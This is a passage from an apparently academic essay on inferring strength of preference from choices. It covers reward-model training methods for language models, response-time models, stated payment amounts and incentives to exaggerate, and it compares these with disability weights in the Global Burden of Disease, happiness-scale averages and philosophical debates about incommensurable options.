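Under these assumptions, even one comparison per person can reveal average utility. In the divided population from the previous section, 67.6% of people gain 1 from x relative to y and 32.4% lose 4. The average effect is −0.62, but x wins half of its comparisons with y. If the developer can write a reply that goes only a tenth of the way from y to x, and everyone's gains and losses shrink in proportion, people gain 0.1 or lose 0.4, and the new reply wins 48.5% of its comparisons with y. The logistic curve is nearly straight over such small differences, so the win rate now reflects the average.

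This doesn't contradict the impossibility results for anonymous comparisons, because those results allow any utilities over a fixed list of replies, while here we assume that utility changes in proportion to a reply's features. That assumption may be reasonable for length or friendliness, but a tenth of a dangerous omission might do Carla no harm. The developer would also need several thousand answers to distinguish 48.5% from 50%.

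In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study people who always answer the same comparison the same way, so strength of preference cannot be inferred from small steps. They represent each person's tastes as an arrow whose direction shows how the person trades off features. For every answer, the developer draws an arrow from the features of the rejected reply to those of the chosen one. If the questions cover all directions evenly, the average of these answer arrows points in the direction of the average taste. The developer can then identify the replies with the highest average utility from one comparison per person.

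The calculation works because Ge and colleagues give every person's arrow a length of 1. Suppose 60% of people have weights of 1 for detail and 0 for friendliness, and 40% have weights of −0.6 and 0.8. The average weights are 0.36 and 0.32, so more detail is better overall. If the second group cares three times as much, their weights are −1.8 and 2.4, and the averages become −0.12 and 0.96. More detail is then worse overall, although everyone gives the same answers as before. Setting the lengths to 1 gives everyone's utilities the same variance, if replies vary evenly in all directions.

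One comparison per person still does not show how far people differ from the average. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of directions. For example, we can tell whether a taste for detail and a taste for friendliness go together by counting how often the same person picks a more detailed reply in one pair and a friendlier reply in another.

Halpern and colleagues conclude that such data would let developers optimise any measure of social welfare. They compare a reply that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first reply scores higher under the Nash rule, which multiplies utilities. However, the Nash rule needs a zero point for each person's utility, which choices don't provide. Ge and colleagues set a zero point in their models by assuming that a reply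 whose features are all zero is worth nothing to anybody.

### Graded answers

Developers can ask whether one reply is slightly better or much better, instead of asking a second question. Ge and colleagues assume that people report a strong preference when the difference in utility exceeds a fixed threshold. For almost every threshold, one such answer per person identifies the whole distribution of tastes. But the threshold has to be the same for everyone. If Dora says "much better" at half the difference that Emil requires, the method will overstate the strength of her preferences relative to his.

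Developers also need to turn the words into numbers before training. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions two ways of doing this, which a project called HelpSteer2-Preference studied. If F is the logistic curve and m is a number assigned to the answer, the two losses have the general form

margin: −log F(r(x) − r(y) − m)

weight: −m × log F(r(x) − r(y))

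The margin version trains the model to leave a larger score gap when the preference is strong. The weighted version penalizes mistakes on strong preferences more heavily. In both cases, the developer has to decide whether "much better" should count as 2, 3 or 10 times "slightly better", because the answers give only the order of these labels.

### Response times

People tend to decide quickly when one option seems much better and slowly when the options seem close. Psychologists and neuroscientists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, which they have applied to choices about food, money and advertising. In the model, a person choosing between options x and y keeps a running total of noisy evidence. The total drifts at a speed v, which is the difference in utility between x and y. The person chooses x when the total reaches a threshold b, or y when it reaches −b. One justification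 for the model is that people are learning which option is better, but thinking for longer has a downside.

With the noise set to 1, the model implies

P(x chosen over y) = F(2bv)

average decision time = b × tanh(bv) / v

The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model, with 2b as the choice sharpness, but the times add information. Suppose b is ½ for everyone and an indifferent person takes 10 seconds on average. Someone who gains 1 from x then takes 9.2 seconds on average, and someone who loses 4 takes 4.8. Choices split evenly in both the divided and the indifferent population, but their times differ. In the divided population, people who choose x take 9.2 seconds on average and people who choose y take 6.4, while in the indifferent population both groups take 10.

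In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Federico Echenique and colleagues prove that one timed choice per person is enough to identify the average of v. Their method gives each choice a weight that depends only on its time, adds the weights of the choices for x, subtracts those for y, and divides by the number of people. In our example, the formula gives these weights:

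| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 18 |
| 2.5 seconds | 6 |
| 5 seconds | 2.0 |
| 10 seconds | 0.3 |
| 20 seconds | 0.01 |

No other smooth weighting gives the right average for every possible population. The result also doesn't require people to reveal their identities or answer twice. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on real choices between receiving money sooner or later. Its estimates were about as good as estimates made with the threshold known in advance, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased however much data they used.

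The table also shows how fragile the method could be with ordinary annotators. Someone who clicks after one second without reading counts as much as nearly 60 people who think for ten seconds. The method also estimates b mainly from the fastest responses, so a fixed reading time in every measurement would distort the estimate unless the developer subtracted it first. Echenique and colleagues discuss a correction for this, but the time it takes to read two long answers varies by prompt and annotator. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, so developers would have to start collecting them.

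Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that assuming people share a threshold is equivalent to assuming they share a choice sharpness. Response times could help test this assumption if each person answered many questions. Dora's log-odds of 3 could mean that she cares three times as much as Emil or that she answers three times as consistently. She would take about 6 seconds on average to answer in the first case and about 54 in the second, because she would wait for much more evidence.

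But this test assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy and arrives at the same speed. If Dora differs from Emil only in thinking four times as fast, a model that sets the noise to 1 for both will estimate that her preferences are twice as strong and her threshold is half as high. Multiplying her drift, threshold and noise by the same number would also leave her choices and response times unchanged. Response times therefore measure preferences relative to noise, as just noticeable differences do, and we still have to decide whether equal noise means equal welfare.

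### Ranking answers by strength

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by using only the order of response times within groups of comparable answers. It can compare Ana's fast answers with her slow ones without comparing her times with Ben's. It can also group answers by text complexity or labelling session. The method requires only that stronger preferences lead to faster answers within each group.

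Suppose Ana answers one question quickly and another slowly. Let s₁ and s₂ be the score gaps between the chosen and rejected replies in the fast and slow comparisons. Training tries to maximise

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The first factor is larger when the fast answer has the larger gap. The 1 in each denominator represents a made-up comparison with a gap of zero. This comparison is always ranked last, so the model also learns to score chosen replies higher than rejected ones. If the gaps are 2 for the fast answer and 1 for the slow one, the product is 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers the product to 0.22, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is the same either way. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

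Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a test of whether a model has learned magnitudes. They take many pairs of options and calculate the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the utility differences, ignoring which option is better. A score of 1 means the predicted sizes are perfectly proportional to the true ones, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about them. In experiments on synthetic data, ResponseRank matched a standard Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. This advantage disappeared when they shuffled the response times.

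Because the response times were simulated, this result shows that the method can use an informative signal, but not that real annotators provide one. The method also fits a single utility function to everyone. It compares times only within each person's answers, which keeps differences in people's speed from affecting it but also discards any evidence that one person cares more than another. The correlation test would not detect this loss, because multiplying all the predicted utilities by ten leaves the score unchanged.

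Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators as the signal of preference strength in their language-model experiments, and again reported better performance with less data. Agreement is easy to collect, but annotators can agree more about a trivial improvement than about an important one, as in the earlier example of the spelling mistake and the drug dose. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* notes that disagreement can also come from an unclear task or legitimate differences in preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* considers whether it can also come from people who had no clear preference but had to choose. Treating disagreement as weak preference therefore risks ignoring the cases where the sizes of gains and losses matter most.

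### Asking for an amount

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. They do this because they prove that comparisons recording only which reply is better cannot always identify the best model. The proof uses two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts, and two developers who agree about which reply is better on each prompt but disagree about which improvement matters more. The two developers give identical labels, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both, and that choice will be wrong for one of them.

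The theorem concerns a single developer's trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum explicitly set aside the problem of combining different people's preferences. They show that with enough payment data, a developer can recover the right trade-offs by choosing scores that minimise

Σ [r(better reply) − r(worse reply) − w]²

where w is the stated payment. This assumes that a dollar always adds the same amount to the developer's utility.

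They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, using prompts from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. The annotators said informally that giving an amount took 6% to 10% longer than a comparison alone. In one randomly selected example with a high value, 6.34, the worse reply to a question about data structures was just an error message. In an example with a low value, 0.13, both replies explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but the better one was more formal and informative.

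To check whether the amounts contained useful information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on them and another on ordinary comparisons. The model trained on amounts had a 55.92% lower mean squared error when predicting amounts in held-out data, which is good evidence that the amounts are not just noise. But part of the gap may arise because ordinary training doesn't try to match amounts, so its scores can be the wrong size even when they are in the right order. The test also measures how well the model predicts what annotators said they would pay, which may differ from how much the improvement matters.

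They also found that the amounts cluster more closely around the centre than they would under a logistic distribution, and treated this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. That inference is weaker, because the model describes how people's choices vary for a given gap and allows the gaps themselves to have any distribution across pairs.

The amounts did help in later tests, though some of the improvements were small:

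| Test | Ordinary comparisons | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model the annotator preferred, when the models differed on three prompts | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranked held-out replies correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, giving more weight to pairs with larger amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, counting only stylistic differences | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

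The first row is the most direct test, because the annotators said which whole model they preferred. The researchers had tried several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the result may overstate the benefit. The other rows suggest that stated strengths of preference mainly change which mistakes a model makes. Training on them improved performance where the stakes were larger and worsened it on style, as one would hope if they reflect importance. A further experiment used a reward model's scores as the true preferences. Training on the exact differences between scores gave a 50% higher average reward than training on their direction alone, which shows how useful magnitudes could be if annotators reported them without error.

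### Whose dollars count

The annotators didn't pay anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite economic research that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. If annotators overstated every amount by the same percentage, the trade-offs would stay the same. The trade-offs would be distorted if annotators exaggerated more for some improvements than others, perhaps because safety sounds more important when they don't have to pay for it.

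Even accurate dollar amounts would not measure welfare in a common unit, since an extra dollar can matter more to a poor person than to a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this by proving that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. But the constant here differs from person to person, which can change which option has the larger total across people.

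A single developer can reasonably use the adjustment to correct for annotators who habitually give large or small numbers. But it can distort the comparison if annotators see different prompts. Suppose two annotators both value a stylistic improvement at $1. One sees only stylistic differences, and the amounts she gives have a standard deviation of $1. The other sees the same mix, except that one prompt in a hundred involves a medical error he values avoiding at $100, which raises his standard deviation to about $10. After the adjustment, the same stylistic improvement counts about ten times as much when the first annotator labels it as when the second does.

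In the main dataset, only one person labelled each pair, so the developer could not compare two people's amounts for the same improvement. On a small separate set, the annotators' judgements matched about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum sometimes set the value of a reference improvement to 1 and asked for other values relative to it, then combined these answers with the dollar amounts. The reference improvement is another possible common unit, but treating it as a unit of welfare would assume that it does everyone the same amount of good.

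### The incentive to exaggerate

If a developer adds up stated magnitudes, people who care about the outcome have a reason to exaggerate. In one version of the headache example, the short reply x makes Carla overlook only a trivial ailment.

| Reports | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum | Chosen reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | x |
| Carla exaggerates | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | y |
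| Everyone reports the maximum of 10 | +10 | +10 | −10 | +10 | x |

Carla can get the reply she wants by tripling the loss she reports, but Ana and Ben can exaggerate too. If the developer sets a maximum, everyone has an incentive to report it, and the sum becomes a majority vote. The final row would be the same even if Carla were really at risk of overlooking a serious illness, so the developer would learn which reply each person prefers but not how strongly.

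A different formula would not help. Suppose a rule made y more likely when Carla reported a loss of 3 than when she reported a loss of 1. If her true loss were 1, she would do better to report 3. If reporting 3 instead made y less likely, she would do better to report 1 when her true loss was 3. A rule that never rewards lying must therefore treat both reports alike. The same argument applies to every person and every pair of magnitudes, so with two replies and no payments, no rule can use magnitudes and also give everyone a reason to be honest. This also holds for rules that choose at random, and for response times if people know that fast clicks count for more.

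Payments can remove the incentive to exaggerate. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism charges anyone whose report changes the decision an amount equal to the net loss this causes others. If Carla's report changes the decision from x to y, she pays 2, because Ana and Ben each lose 1. She would pay that to avoid a loss of 10, but not to avoid a loss of 1, so she has no reason to exaggerate. But the payments have to be real, and the mechanism then maximises the total that people are willing to pay, so Carla's illness counts for less if she is too poor to pay.

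A developer could instead give each person a fixed budget of points to spread across many prompts. Whitfill and Slocum mention fixed budgets as a way to improve their method. A fixed budget discourages people from claiming that everything is extremely important, but they may still move points towards decisions they expect to be close. Equal budgets also give everyone the same total influence, even if some people have much more at stake.

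Paid annotators usually have little reason to exaggerate, because they won't have to live with the result, but they may have other incentives. Whitfill and Slocum paid about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with other annotators. An annotator who recognised a dangerous medical error but expected the others to miss it could then earn more by answering as they would.

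## Paired comparisons in measuring the burden of disease

Public health researchers already turn ordinal answers into magnitudes and add them up over whole populations. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. Its latest round, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), covers 204 countries and territories. The unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, while each year lived with an illness counts as a fraction of a DALY. That fraction is the illness's disability weight, which ranges from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death).

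In the 1990s, a panel of health professionals, mostly from high-income countries, set the weights by evaluating 22 conditions and then classifying the rest by analogy, according to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*. They used a method called the person trade-off. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* gives the example of comparing the value of extending healthy people's lives with that of extending the lives of people with a disabling condition. Critics objected to these questions and to who was answering them, so for the 2010 round the researchers asked the general public much simpler questions.

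### Which person is healthier?

*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) describes the new method. Each question gave short, non-medical descriptions of two hypothetical people and asked which of them was healthier. In household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, interviewers put 15 such questions to each of 13,902 adults, including many who had never been to school. Another 16,328 people, from 167 countries, took part online. The household surveys covered 108 health states, and the online survey covered all 220 in the study. Together they collected 379,492 answers.

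The researchers pooled the answers and fitted a probit model, which uses Thurstone's normal curve to turn the share of people who judged one state healthier than another into a distance between the two. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015), a later revision, justifies this on the grounds that people tend to disagree about which of two states is healthier when the losses are similar, and to agree when the losses are very different.

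Pooling is easier to defend here than in reward learning from people's own preferences, because all respondents judge the same hypothetical people. But agreement among respondents is still an imperfect guide to the size of the difference between two states, as with the spelling mistake and the drug dose. Comparing each state with many others reduces this problem. Individual answers were also noisy. When 7,810 respondents saw the same pair at the start and end of the questionnaire, 71% gave the same answer both times.

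### Fixing the zero and the one

The probit positions have an arbitrary zero and unit, so they don't determine whether a year with migraine is 4% or 40% worse than a healthy year. To find out, the researchers asked some of the online respondents to compare the overall health benefits of two programmes, such as one that saves lives and one that prevents an illness. These questions covered 30 of the states.

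Suppose someone thinks that preventing 1,000 deaths does more good than preventing 2,000 cases of a lifelong illness, but less than preventing 5,000. If w is the illness's disability weight, then 1,000 is more than 2,000w and less than 5,000w, so w is between 0.2 and 0.5. As with von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles, the magnitudes come from the numbers in the questions.

The researchers used these answers to convert positions on the comparison scale into weights. Apart from a final averaging step, the conversion has the form

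log[w / (1 − w)] = a + b × position

where higher positions are worse and the programme questions determine a and b. The logarithm keeps every weight between 0 and 1, and Salomon and colleagues chose it because earlier evidence suggested that it fitted disability weights well. It has a large effect on the magnitudes. Three states that are evenly spaced on the comparison scale could have weights of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.55, so the second step would be five times as large as the first.

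### How the weights enter a total

To calculate the years lost to an illness, researchers multiply the number of people living with it by its weight. *The epidemiology and burden of ten mental disorders* describes how they then adjust for people who have several conditions at once and add the years lost to early death. Most mental disorders do not count as causes of death in the study, so their whole measured burden depends on the weights.

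The table below applies two of the 2013 weights to made-up numbers of people and leaves out the adjustment for multiple conditions. The last two columns show the results if a and b were half as large.

| Group | Weight | Healthy years lost | Weight if a and b were halved | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with severe depression for a year | 0.658 | 658 | 0.581 | 581 |
| 10,000 people with moderate anaemia for a year | 0.052 | 520 | 0.190 | 1,900 |
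| 10 people who die 40 years early | 1 | 400 | 1 | 400 |

Depression causes a larger loss than anaemia under the published weights, but anaemia causes more than three times as much loss as depression under the alternative weights. The answers about who is healthier fit both sets equally well, because they determine only the relative positions of the states. The programme questions and the assumed shape of the curve set the zero and the one.

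The researchers decided to count everyone's lost years alike, since neither kind of question showed that one person's lost year matters as much as another's. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which is part of the 2021 round, applies the same weights whatever a person's age, sex or location. Using the programme questions also requires assuming that health adds up across people, because we can infer a weight from someone's answer about 5,000 cases only by assuming that preventing 5,000 cases does 5,000 times as much good as preventing one. If the respondent gives extra priority to saving lives, the calculation will make the illness look milder than they think it is.

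Fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons produces something like the probit positions. Developers usually use these positions as amounts without asking any anchoring questions.

### How firm the anchor is

The anchor is the weakest part of the method. For the 2013 revision, researchers surveyed 30,660 more people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) tested the programme questions, which set the anchor, on this broader sample. Many people seemed to answer at random, and their choices did not vary as they should have with the number of people helped or the severity of the illness.

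The researchers therefore kept the anchor from the 2010 online survey. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on a small number of responses from people who chose to take part. Of all the 2010 online participants, 93% had some higher education. The 2021 round still drew its weights from the 2010 and 2013 surveys, so the way illness is weighed against death for the whole world depends on this group's answers.

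Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, tried to fix both ends of the scale from paired comparisons, without a separate anchor, by including "full health" and "being dead" among the states that people compared. But nearly everyone judges a person in full health to be healthier than a person with a serious illness, and such near-certain choices provide little information about how far apart the two states are. The position of full health then depends heavily on comparisons with very mild conditions and on the assumed curve.

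### Agreement across countries

Salomon and colleagues found strong agreement about the relative positions of health states. The correlation between each survey's results and the pooled results was at least 0.9, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. Results from the highly educated online sample and from Tanzania, where education levels were lowest, had a correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that judgements about health do not differ completely between cultures.

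The household surveys are limited evidence for using one set of weights everywhere. They did not include the programme questions, so they do not show whether people in different countries would trade illness against death at the same rate. Correlations can also be high even when many weights differ. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, surveyed 37,318 people and found a high correlation with the 2013 weights, but 24.3% of the weights differed by more than a factor of two. A change in a weight from 0.01 to 0.02 barely affects the correlation but doubles the measured burden of living with a common mild condition.

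*Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) reports that weights derived in a poor community in Cape Town differed significantly from the global ones. Some countries now estimate their own weights. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) uses paired comparisons from 3,994 people to do this. National weights may fit local views better, but if two countries use different weights, the same illness can count for more in one than in the other.

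### Healthier and better off

Someone who cannot have the child they want may be perfectly healthy but much worse off. In the 2010 estimates, the disability weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to about 0.01, and the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20. Salomon and colleagues suggest that the weight for blindness may have fallen partly because respondents were judging health instead of welfare.

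They chose health because many laws and treaties give it a special status, and because they thought people in different societies were more likely to agree about it. They note that the same loss of health can reduce welfare by different amounts depending on whether a society has disability and health insurance. This is a reasonable defence of the weights as a measure of health, but it also means that adding up DALYs doesn't add up welfare. We would need to know how much each loss of health matters to the person who has it to do that.

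The descriptions do not fully separate the state of a person's body from its social effects. The 2010 description of complete hearing loss left out the social effects, and its disability weight was 0.033. When the researchers added difficulties in communicating and relating to other people, the weight rose to 0.215. How isolated a deaf person is depends partly on how others treat them, so the new description covers more than the state of their body. The weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck also rose, from 0.047 to 0.296, after the description mentioned incontinence. Salomon and colleagues conclude that such changes in wording matter more than differences between countries.

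Moral disapproval may also affect the answers. The descriptions of drug dependence named drug use as the cause of the person's problems, while most other descriptions avoided naming causes. The weights for drug dependence were higher than in previous studies, and the researchers suspect that mentioning drug use was part of the reason.

### Averages on happiness scales

Economists who study happiness have a similar dispute about ratings. Surveys ask people to choose from ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and researchers often number the answers and compare averages. Here are two made-up groups.

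| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if scored 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 75% | 15% | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| B | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Group A has the higher average if the two steps are equal, but group B does if the top step is twice as large. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that real survey data almost never show which group is happier on average unless we add assumptions about how happiness is distributed. People who give the same answer need not be equally happy. So even if group A gave better answers throughout, a few people in group B could be so far above the threshold for "very happy" that they raise its average above group A's.

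Researchers often assume that happiness follows a normal curve in each group, which lets them estimate each group's mean μ and standard deviation σ from the answers. But if h is a person's happiness on this scale, eʰ puts everyone in the same order and fits the answers just as well. The average of eʰ is

e^(μ + σ²/2)

so a wider spread raises it. If group A has μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, and group B has μ = 0 and σ = 1.2, group A has the higher average of h. The averages of eʰ are 1.82 for A and 2.05 for B, so the ranking reverses. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, a strong enough transformation that stretches the bottom of the scale can reverse the ranking instead. Only equal spreads rule this out. As with anonymous comparisons in reward learning, collecting more answers of the same kind would not help.

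Bond and Lang applied this argument to nine areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in each, using transformations they consider plausible. Their account of the empirical results, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, covers findings about age, marriage, children, inflation and unemployment. They note that the conclusions depend on beliefs about the distribution of happiness or on the choice of social welfare function. We could read eʰ as a better measure of happiness, or as a decision to give extra weight to gains among people who are already happy.

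### Do people use the scales evenly?

One reply accepts the mathematics but questions whether people use the scales in such uneven ways. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure unevenness with a number C, which is 0 when every step on a scale is the same size and 1 when a single step accounts for the whole range. They then estimated C in four ways, using a sample of 1,268 people in the UK:

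- They told half the sample to treat the steps on a life-satisfaction scale as equal, then compared the two halves' answers.
- They asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10, then asked for their actual height.
- They did the same for weight.
- They had people use sliders to show how far apart they thought the steps on the satisfaction scale were.

The estimates of C ranged from 0.105 to 0.151, so people's use of the scales was only mildly uneven. This fits earlier evidence, such as Kaiser and Oswald's finding that people's reported satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health had a nearly linear relationship with their likelihood of later leaving or quitting.

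The four methods gave similar estimates of how uneven the steps were but differed on which ones were larger. The height and weight tests also assume that people rate their satisfaction the same way they rate their bodies. Still, all four methods would have to be badly wrong in the same direction to miss the extreme unevenness that some reversals require.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals. If any increasing transformation is allowed, about 60% of the results can change sign, so that something that seemed to raise wellbeing seems to lower it. With transformations about as uneven as those in the experiments, the share falls to about 20%, so Bond and Lang's objection puts far fewer findings in doubt than if any increasing transformation were plausible.

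The reply works much less well for magnitudes. Kaiser and Lepinteur looked at how much extra income would make up for being unemployed and found that mild unevenness could change the answer by a factor of ten. Other researchers avoid the problem by comparing medians, which keep their order under any increasing transformation, but a group's median happiness does not determine its total.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also set aside whether a 6 out of 10 means the same for different people. Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected the assumption that different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way. So even if each person's scale were evenly spaced, we would still lack a common unit across people.

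## Incommensurable options and forced choices

The questions that anchor disability weights assume that everyone has a switching point, a number of illnesses whose prevention does exactly as much good as saving 1,000 lives. Reward models rely on a similar assumption about every pair of responses, because each response gets a single score, and two scores must either be equal or differ. Some choices may not fit this pattern.

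Suppose Carla has to choose between two treatments and knows exactly what each would do. Treatment A would give her six more years with constant fatigue, and treatment B would give her four more years in which she feels well. After thinking it over, she finds neither better. Her doctors then offer A+, an improved version of treatment A that gives her one extra month.

1. Neither A nor B is better for Carla.
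2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B, because one month doesn't settle the choice.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B. It is not, so A and B are not equally good. Options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry notes that Luce, who formulated the Choice Axiom, published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

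Options can involve several values without being incommensurable, because incommensurability is a relation between particular options. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. These involve very different values, but the first is obviously better. Carla would choose A if it gave her twelve years, and B if A gave her only four, although both choices involve length and quality of life. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, instead uses the word for values that have no common unit, but she similarly says that we may still be able to tell which of two things is better without a common unit.

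Uncertainty about the consequences is a separate problem. Wang discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Even if he had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, the choice would have been hard.

### What the test can miss

Ordinary utilities can produce the same three judgements if Carla notices only large differences. Suppose she notices a difference only when it exceeds 1 unit, and A, B and A+ are worth 0, 0.9 and 1.1 to her. She sees that A+ is better than A, but she sees no difference between B and A or between B and A+.

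We can check for this by improving A twice. If a further improvement, A++, is noticeably better than A+, it must be worth more than 2.1, so Carla should notice that it is better than B. If she still finds neither A++ nor B better, a single threshold for all comparisons cannot explain her judgments. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also distinguish limited discernment from real incomparability, which they model by giving a person more than one utility function.

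The argument also assumes that "better" and "equally good" are transitive, which may not hold for people's actual preferences. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data in which people's choices under uncertainty violated both transitivity and completeness (the condition that, for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent). Someone with intransitive preferences could be indifferent between A and B, prefer A+ to A, and still not prefer A+ to B.

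### Four accounts of hard choices

Joseph Raz held that options like these can be incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. His example was a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Raz also argued that refusing some comparisons is part of certain relationships. Many people would be indignant at being offered money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thought that someone who regards companionship as exchangeable for money is incapable of having it. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

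Chang herself thinks many such options are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. She asks us to compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that calling them equally creative seems wrong. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang thinks such a small difference between neighboring sculptors could not turn comparability into incomparability, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Critics reply that the same kind of reasoning would show that removing hairs one at a time never makes anyone bald.

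John Broome attributes hard choices to vagueness. It can be neither true nor false that A is better than B, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man is bald. His argument concerns the edges of the range where neither option seems better. Suppose we lengthen the life that A offers. At nine years, B clearly isn't better than A, but it is unclear whether A is better than B. At twelve years, A is clearly better. Broome's principle is that if B is definitely not better than A, and it is not false that A is better than B, then A is better. A would therefore be better at nine years, and the case would not be unclear. So a range of true incommensurability could not have blurred edges, and because sharp edges are implausible, Broome concludes that there is only vagueness.

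Several philosophers have offered counterexamples to Broome's principle, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* describes a formal model that allows for both incomparability and indeterminacy caused by vague comparative terms. But the small-improvement argument alone doesn't distinguish between the two, as *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out.

On the fourth account, one treatment is better or they are equal, and Carla doesn't know which. She knows all the medical facts, but she might still not know how much fatigue matters. This can explain why an extra month doesn't settle the matter. If A might be better than B by the equivalent of two years, or worse by the same amount, one month does little to reduce her doubt. The difficulty for this view is that if both possibilities are equally likely, A+ is better than B by one month on average. That is a reason to choose A+, but people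 facing such choices often feel no such reason.

| Account | How A and B are related | What would settle their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | By no positive relation | Nothing, because no pair of scores is correct |
| Parity | By a fourth relation | Nothing, because two numbers cannot stand in that relation |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better, or whether they are equal | A decision to use "better" more precisely |
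| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but we don't know which | More knowledge, if we can get it |

Only on the last account is a reward model estimating something that was there all along.

### What a forced choice does to the scores

Preference datasets often do not record when people consider two options tied or cannot compare them. Some developers discard these pairs, and many others require an answer.

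Suppose Carla repeatedly has to choose between two of three options: A, B and A+, an improved version of A. She picks at random when neither option is better, and she recognises A+ as better than A 95% of the time. We then fit a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, weighting the three pairs equally.

| Comparison | Carla's choices | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 50% | 66% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
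| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |

The best fit matches each option's overall win rate, which is why it gives the Borda order. B wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so it ends up exactly halfway between them. If g is the gap on either side of B, and F is the logistic curve, the condition for A+ is

F(g) + F(2g) = 0.50 + 0.95

which gives g = 0.66. The model has invented a preference for B over A and another for A+ over B. It has also shrunk the real gap between A+ and A from 2.94 to 1.33.

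As with the earlier Borda examples, the result depends on the mix of comparisons. If ten of every twelve were between A+ and A, the model would predict that A+ beats B 78% of the time. If only one in 21 were, it would predict 54%.

The invented preference may do little harm when Carla is the only person affected. On a theory of rational choice that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls maximisation, a choice is justified if no other option is better, so recommending B over A is no mistake. But when welfare is summed across people, B's false advantage of 0.66 over A could outweigh a real loss of 0.5 to someone else. If A+ is unavailable, training with a weak penalty could also turn that false advantage into a near-certain recommendation of B.

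### Other causes of the same pattern

The misfit in the table could in principle reveal incommensurability. No set of Bradley–Terry scores produces win rates of 50%, 50% and 95%, and a few dozen answers to each question would usually be enough to detect the misfit. But other things can produce the same rates.

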